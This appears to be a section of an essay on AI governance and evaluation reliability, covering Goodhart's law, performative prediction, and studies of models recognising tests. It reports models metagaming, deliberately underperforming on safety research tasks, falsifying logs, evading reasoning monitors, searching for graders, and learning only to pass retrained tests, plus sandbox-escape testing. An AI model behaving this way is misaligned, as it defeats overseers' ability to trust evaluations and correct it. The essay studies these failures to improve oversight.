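Both proposals take the feedback loop from environmental management but leave out the rival models that make its feedback informative. *The AI Evaluability Gap* has a similar loop for a single organisation, which goes from observation to evidence, confidence, a decision, monitoring and then updated evidence. Srivastava comes closer to the ecologists by stating in advance how each kind of change affects the evidence, but a team can use this only to decide when to test again and still needs rival explanations to choose the test.

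*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) proposes simulating how companies would respond to a rule before adopting it, since they may restructure their products to stay below a threshold. The proposal rests mainly on an analogy with research on why engineering students drop out, which is weak evidence that such simulations would work for AI companies. An essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* objects that adaptive governance relies too much on its measuring instruments. The essay recommends a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

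### Where the method fits and where it fails

The ecologists' screening questions give very different answers for different AI decisions:

| Decision | Does it recur? | Can monitoring show which explanation is right? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a hosted chatbot | Yes, often | Yes, for fairly common failures | Yes |
| Publishing a model's weights | Only with the next model | Partly, since private use leaves few records | No |
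| Preventing a rare catastrophe | Yes, but the outcome almost never does | Rarely in time | Often not |
| Reducing misuse across the industry | Yes | Partly, since each company sees only its own users | Only for its own model |

A hosted chatbot is probably a better candidate than most fisheries, because the company controls the system, can experiment on a random share of users, and gets results in days instead of years.

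Safeguards are hard to revise once a model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because nobody can enforce most of its restrictions on them. A developer can still learn from one open release before deciding on the next, but it can't correct the first. It therefore has to do most of its learning before publication, through the gradual, gated or hosted release that Ziosi and colleagues list among the strategies for different levels of risk.

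Rare catastrophes provide little evidence for the update rule. Suppose one explanation puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. If a team initially gives them equal weight, ten years without a disaster will move the weights only from 50% each to about 49.8% and 50.2%. The team can learn faster from near misses, such as attempts to escape a sandbox, but it needs a convincing estimate of how often a near miss would turn into a disaster. Johnson and Pine recommend other methods when people can't even identify what they are uncertain about.

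They also consider the method a poor fit where many decision makers pursue their own aims. A developer that blocks a group of attackers will reduce misuse of its own model, but the attackers may have moved to a competitor's. A company that withdraws a model can also lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers share information about threats and agree on a common approach to corrections. Without this coordination, each company can learn to manage its own product while the total risk keeps rising.

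### Whether learning comes too late

The precautionary objection is that learning from outcomes lets harm happen first. In law, the precautionary principle supports acting before there is conclusive proof of a risk, and often requires those proposing a risky activity to show first that it is safe. Critics reply that this gives up too many of the benefits of new technology.

Kolt and colleagues argue that precaution can pass a cost-benefit test when harm spreads through connected systems. Delay then tends to multiply the damage, while the burden of early action often grows steadily. If an unchecked fault causes 1 unit of damage in its first week and the weekly damage then doubles, waiting eight weeks for conclusive evidence would allow 255 units of damage. A safeguard with a burden of 5 units a week would total 40 over the same period. If the damage stayed at 1 unit a week, waiting would allow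 only 8 units and would be the better choice.

Regulators may need to act on incomplete evidence. Kolt and colleagues give the example of tightening safety standards when interim red-teaming results show a dangerous capability.

Adaptive management can accommodate much of this. A developer can begin with a few users and strong restrictions, then treat each relaxation as an experiment, to be reversed if a specified result occurs. The plan for the doubled rate is similarly cautious because the company withdraws the update even when the evidence is unclear. If the restrictions were permanent, like permanently strict duck seasons, the developer might never learn whether they were needed.

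This reply doesn't work when the first mistake can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no later decisions about that model to improve, and if a catastrophe comes without near misses, the developer has nothing to learn from in time. In those cases the developer should have to show that the model is safe before releasing it, even though this will keep some harmless models private.

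## When the system responds to being evaluated

A developer can show before release that a model is safe only if the tests measure what they seem to measure. A valid test can become invalid once people rely on it, because developers change their models in response to tests and some models can recognise a test while taking it.

### Developers, training and models

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, described what people now call Goodhart's law: a measure becomes a worse guide once people treat it as a target. Suppose a company pays its safety team bonuses for a better score on 500 known attack prompts. The team will work on prompts like those 500, so the score will improve faster than protection against other attacks, even if nobody cheats.

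Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests by writing software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Gasser and colleagues point out in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that an AI developer could similarly build a system that behaves differently under test conditions.

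Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because it makes any behavior that earns high scores more common. If the score depends on a program passing checks, a model may learn to write correct code or to exploit a flaw in the checks.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it never trained on that test. This is harder to detect than optimisation for a particular test. If a developer or a training process has fitted a model to particular questions, its score will usually drop on new ones. But a model that recognises tests in general may recognise a new test too. Detecting the difference requires comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, as the researchers did when they took Volkswagen's cars onto the road.

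### When a published measure changes what it measures

A measure can change what it measures even when nobody is trying to game it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road.

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant publishes a monthly forecast of how many hidden instructions in every 100,000 will succeed. Customers check the assistant's work more carefully when the forecast is high, so a forecast of x leads to an actual rate of 24 − 0.5x. If the company forecasts 20, the rate is 14. It then forecasts 14, customers check less carefully, and the rate rises to 17. If the company keeps using each month's rate as the next forecast, the next rates are 15.5 and 16.25, and the forecasts eventually settle at 16, which matches the actual rate.

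Now suppose customers react three times as strongly, so the rate is 40 − 1.5x. A forecast of 16 would still come true, but a company that starts with a forecast of 20, then uses each month's actual rate as its next forecast, will see rates of 10, 25, 2.5 and 36.25. Its forecasts will be further off each month.

Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. For error measures that are smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), they proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if

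ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the bowl curves, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the data or parameters do. With squared error, γ/β is 1 in the customer example. The forecasts settle when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5.

The company could handle the stronger reaction by moving its forecast only halfway towards the latest rate each month. Starting from 20, it would publish 15, then 16.25, then 15.94. A stable forecast isn't necessarily the safest, though. In the milder case, a false forecast of 24 would frighten customers enough to bring the rate down to 12.

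The theorem gives limited reassurance about AI safety tests because it assumes that the same prediction always produces the same response. A new generation of models may respond differently to an old test. The stable point would then move with every release, and the developer may never reach it, however carefully it revises its tests.

### How metagaming grew during training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe how one response to evaluation, metagaming, developed in OpenAI's models. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation the task describes. In one test, the instructions told a model not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether someone might inspect its tool use, and decided to obey because they might. That is good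 behaviour, but it may not continue when the model expects no inspection.

During part of the training that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, before any safety training, the model became more likely to say it was in an alignment test. On alignment tests from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, the share of answers in which it said this rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training contained no alignment tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

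In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise was not simply a result of longer reasoning. Incentives seem to matter more. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over the course of training when the instructions said that a score above a threshold would block deployment, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would block it.

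Later safety training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row could mean that the model learned to act well for good reasons, or that it learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. In the second case, a falling count of metagaming would mean only that the problem had become harder to see.

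Further capability training after safety training may increase a model's reasoning about rewards again. A commenter on the forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as having seen this happen, though they hadn't investigated it in depth. This suggests that a developer should repeat its alignment tests after any further training, even training unrelated to safety.

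More recent models show some of the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models in the o3 family searched for traces of a grader in roughly a quarter to a third of samples on some of its tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that equal scores from a more aware model should count as a step backwards, which seems right if high scores should now be trusted less than before.

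Metagaming is a loose concept, and a high rate of it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A model that receives a strange request can reasonably consider who wrote it and why, as a person would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and they saw it alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one of their tests, reasoning about oversight increased a lot during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

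### Noticing a test and saying so

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so. A tester who counts only how often models spontaneously mention being tested measures the tendency and could miss a much greater ability.

Models have been fairly good at recognising tests since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which researchers from Apollo and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work and 0.83 overall. People scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so the signs of a test were obvious.

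The models also classified real use as a test too often. This error could make a model more careful in real use, if it behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a test. It could also make a model reckless, for example if it damages a real server that it has classified as simulated.

Models rarely mention such suspicions in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. This fits the large gap between tests and real use that the deployment-simulation study found. The figures are probably too low, because reviewers can count only what a model puts into words.

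### When models do worse in tests

OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they noticed a test, the opposite of what most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations. In both settings, an agent partway through a long task met something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide what to do.

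Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, which came from anonymised Codex records. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

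The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. The second inference is an understandable mistake, since a warning in a file may look just like an instruction planted by an attacker. A model that makes this mistake may ignore the warning, believing that this is the right response, and fail the test.

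Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than a correlation. Telling the models they were being evaluated didn't significantly change their success. Telling them the correct purpose raised it substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it.

A score can therefore improve even if a new model treats warnings in real work exactly as its predecessor did. Suppose a model guesses correctly in half of its attempts and wrongly in the other half. At the rates above, it would succeed about 42% of the time. A successor that guessed correctly in 90% of attempts would succeed about 57% of the time, a gain of 15 points.

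The test still had some value, since OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. Suppose three models respect 40%, 50% and 60% of warnings in a test and 70%, 75% and 85% in use. A company could use the test to choose the best of the three, but a required score of 65% would block them all, including the one that respects 85% of real warnings. A company therefore needs to know how test scores relate to behaviour in use before it uses them to set a release threshold.

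The study covers only six models and one kind of decision, and Infobae notes that the researchers could only approximately match test cases with real ones. If the warnings in the test were more ambiguous than real ones, that alone would lower the test scores, but it wouldn't explain the results of the experiment, in which only the stated purpose changed.

### Other experiments on what models believe

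*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, provides some evidence in the other direction. It tests models first in conversation and then in a simulation. The models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks when they had to give a single answer and in 6% when they controlled a simulated robot. All three models with public weights behaved unsafely less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these episodes, behaved unsafely in 24% of them, compared with 39% of its other episodes.

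If suspicion made the models more careful, the tests would underestimate the danger in real use. But nobody varied whether the models believed they were being tested, so suspicion may not have caused the caution. Perhaps the most blatantly dangerous tasks were both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct answer might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably called for the robot to pour a liquid, and had it do so.

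*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to test whether a model will do whatever earns a high score. The researchers change what the model believes about its grader by means other than the prompt, then compare its behaviour. They prefer this to stating the grader's preference in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows it, which worked badly for GPT-5.5. The model probably recognised the stated preference as a trap in some samples, and it sometimes chose the opposite. Someone who saw only those choices would conclude that GPT-5.5 didn't care about its score, when it may have been thinking about the test even more than usual.

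A model can also respond to the apparent purpose of a task without mentioning a test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the real sessions that first raised the concern, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

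OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. One of its researchers suggests that Astra treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows how a tester can detect a response that a model never expresses, by giving it two versions of a task that differ only in their apparent purpose and comparing the results.

### What a pass is worth

Because a response to testing can raise or lower a score, a developer needs to know how much a pass should change its mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the test never fails an aligned model. If the test catches a share d of misaligned models, the chance that a model is misaligned after it passes is

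0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

The second column of the table gives the results. The third shows what happens if the developer starts out much more worried.

| Misaligned models the test catches | Chance of misalignment after a pass, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model is aligned if the test catches 90% of misaligned models, but barely changes the developer's estimate if it catches only 10%. A strong test can become a weak one when models recognise it. If 80% of misaligned models recognise a test, and it catches none of those but 90% of the rest, it catches only 18% overall. A pass then leaves an 8.4% chance that the model is misaligned.

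The AI safety researcher Alexa Pan argues that detection rates like these are poorly established. There is good reason to agree, because measuring a detection rate requires models known to be misaligned, and a developer usually has to create them by deliberately training in a fault. If testers catch 18 of 20 such models, the observed rate is 90%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. At that rate, a model that passed would have a 3.4% chance of being misaligned, instead of 1.1%.

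Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, particularly if the developer's usual tests have already missed the accidental ones, and a bigger sample won't fix this. Counting how often a model mentions a test won't fix it either, because in the warning study, what a model thought the test was about mattered more than whether it noticed the test.

Anthropic has some grounds for greater confidence. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company has built more realistic scenarios using records of real internal work and realistic infrastructure. These scenarios should raise the detection rate, because they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Anthropic also intends to keep several parallel lines of argument, so that its conclusions don't rest on behavioural tests alone.

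But neither measure gives the detection rate. Anthropic itself says that its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers think. A model could even do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of being deployed. A low score on such a test counts as a pass, and the same calculation applies.

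Parallel arguments are valuable if they can fail separately. Suppose a model with a 10% chance of being misaligned passes five tests, each of which catches half of all misaligned models. If the tests fail independently, passing all five lowers that chance to about 0.35%. If the same misaligned models pass all five because they recognise them as tests, the chance falls only to 5.3%, as it would after one test. The results look the same in both cases, so a safety case that relies on several tests should explain why they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

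### Why testing more often can make this worse

Repeated testing, the usual response to stale evidence, can make each pass weaker evidence of alignment if the developer trains against the results. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 100 of them misaligned, and a test that catches 90 of the misaligned ones. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are misaligned, or 1.1%.

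Now suppose the developer retrains the 90 models that failed until they pass, and that this fixes half of them and teaches the other half only how to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, and 55 of them (5.5%) are misaligned, down from 100. A developer who still assumes a passing model has a 1.1% chance of being misaligned underestimates the risk by a factor of five, and running the same test again would catch none of the 55.

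A developer that tests every week has 52 occasions a year to train against the results, compared with one for a developer that tests only once before release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers could also do this after release, by turning failures they catch in use into new tests and then training until the models pass. Each round could favour models that recognise which behaviour people are checking. Test questions that leak into training data add to the problem.

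Training on past failures can also work well, as it seems to have done for OpenAI's long-running model, perhaps partly because it fixed an underlying weakness. OpenAI says its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. That skill should carry over to situations that aren't in any test, while learning to avoid particular phrases a grader dislikes probably wouldn't.

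The harm comes from feeding results back into training, so a developer can test a deployed model as often as it likes if the weights stay frozen. It should also keep some tests that it never trains on and never shows to the people who design the training. Those tests will also become less reliable, though more slowly. If a developer rejects ten versions of a model because of a hidden test and releases the eleventh, it has selected for passing that test without training on it. It should therefore record how many versions it tried, because a pass at the eleventh attempt is weaker evidence than a pass at the first.

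### Whether the remedies escape the measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues call all of this a measurement trap and think it undermines adaptive governance. An agency that adjusts its rules as evidence comes in has to assume that its measurements are reliable enough to guide the changes. But with AI, the evidence comes from tests that developers and models are already adapting to. They would rather have regulators check whether a test still measures what it should before interpreting its results. When a test stops working, they would treat that as a finding about the industry as well as a reason to write a new test.

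They overstate how quickly models adapt to evaluations when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it, and that performance evolves immediately. That isn't true of a model with frozen weights, which can recognise a test but can't learn from it after the session ends. Most current systems adapt between versions, which gives evaluators some time. Their argument would apply more fully to systems that learn continually from use.

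Ecologists have answered part of the argument by testing the duck models against a forecast of no change. But they could use each spring's mallard count to see which forecast was wrong, and a hidden fault in an AI model may never produce a comparable measurement.

In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, because improvement on one often hides a decline on another. For hiring software, they would measure how well it identifies good candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works as well on new kinds of applicants. This makes it harder for a developer to look good by optimising a single number. Using several measures helps much less with a model that recognises tests, because such a model may recognise all of them. Adding evidence that doesn't come from tests, such as production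 traffic, would be more useful than adding more tests.

They also want independent reviewers to check periodically whether each measure still tracks what it is supposed to. The warning signs include a sudden increase in near-perfect scores, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and better scores without better outcomes. These signs would probably reveal a developer that was training for the test, but would be less likely to reveal a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched, because the outcome data come from monitoring, and the model may behave well during monitoring too.

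Reviewers also need something to compare test results with. For common failures, they can use real cases, as Hsu and Arnesen did, though OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see those cases. For rare and serious failures, there may be no real cases to use.

Gasser and colleagues suggest using several evaluators with different incentives so that no single interest controls the process. OpenAI's four outside assessors are a partial example. thezvi reports that Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is better than adding another behavioural test, because evidence about training doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves when tested. But OpenAI chose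 all four assessors, and thezvi argues that they have less than the employee-level access its chief executive promised.

The sunset clauses they recommend put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an evaluation framework, and they limit how long developers and models can adapt to one test. The period before a framework expires would need to be short for the clauses to have much effect. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has greater awareness of tests, was released within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, so a test renewed once a year could be out of date for several releases.

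A badly written clause could also help a careless developer, who would have one less requirement to meet if a test lapsed and nothing replaced it. The permission that relied on the test should therefore lapse with it, as in Srivastava's register. Even then, whoever renews the test needs evidence that it works, and that evidence comes from other tests and monitoring, which can decay in the same way.

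These remedies only slow the problem down. A developer can rely on them less if it limits what a model can do, regardless of how the model behaves. OpenAI says that during research it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and runs frontier training without live internet access.

Such limits still need testing, which OpenAI does partly by asking its strongest models to break out of its sandboxes. If a model holds back, a weak sandbox will look strong. The company can reduce this risk by having human attackers and older, less aware models try as well, and by checking whether the newest model finds weaknesses that engineers have planted for it. A model that misses several easy ones is either less capable than expected or holding back. Either way, its failure to escape is poor evidence that the sandbox works.
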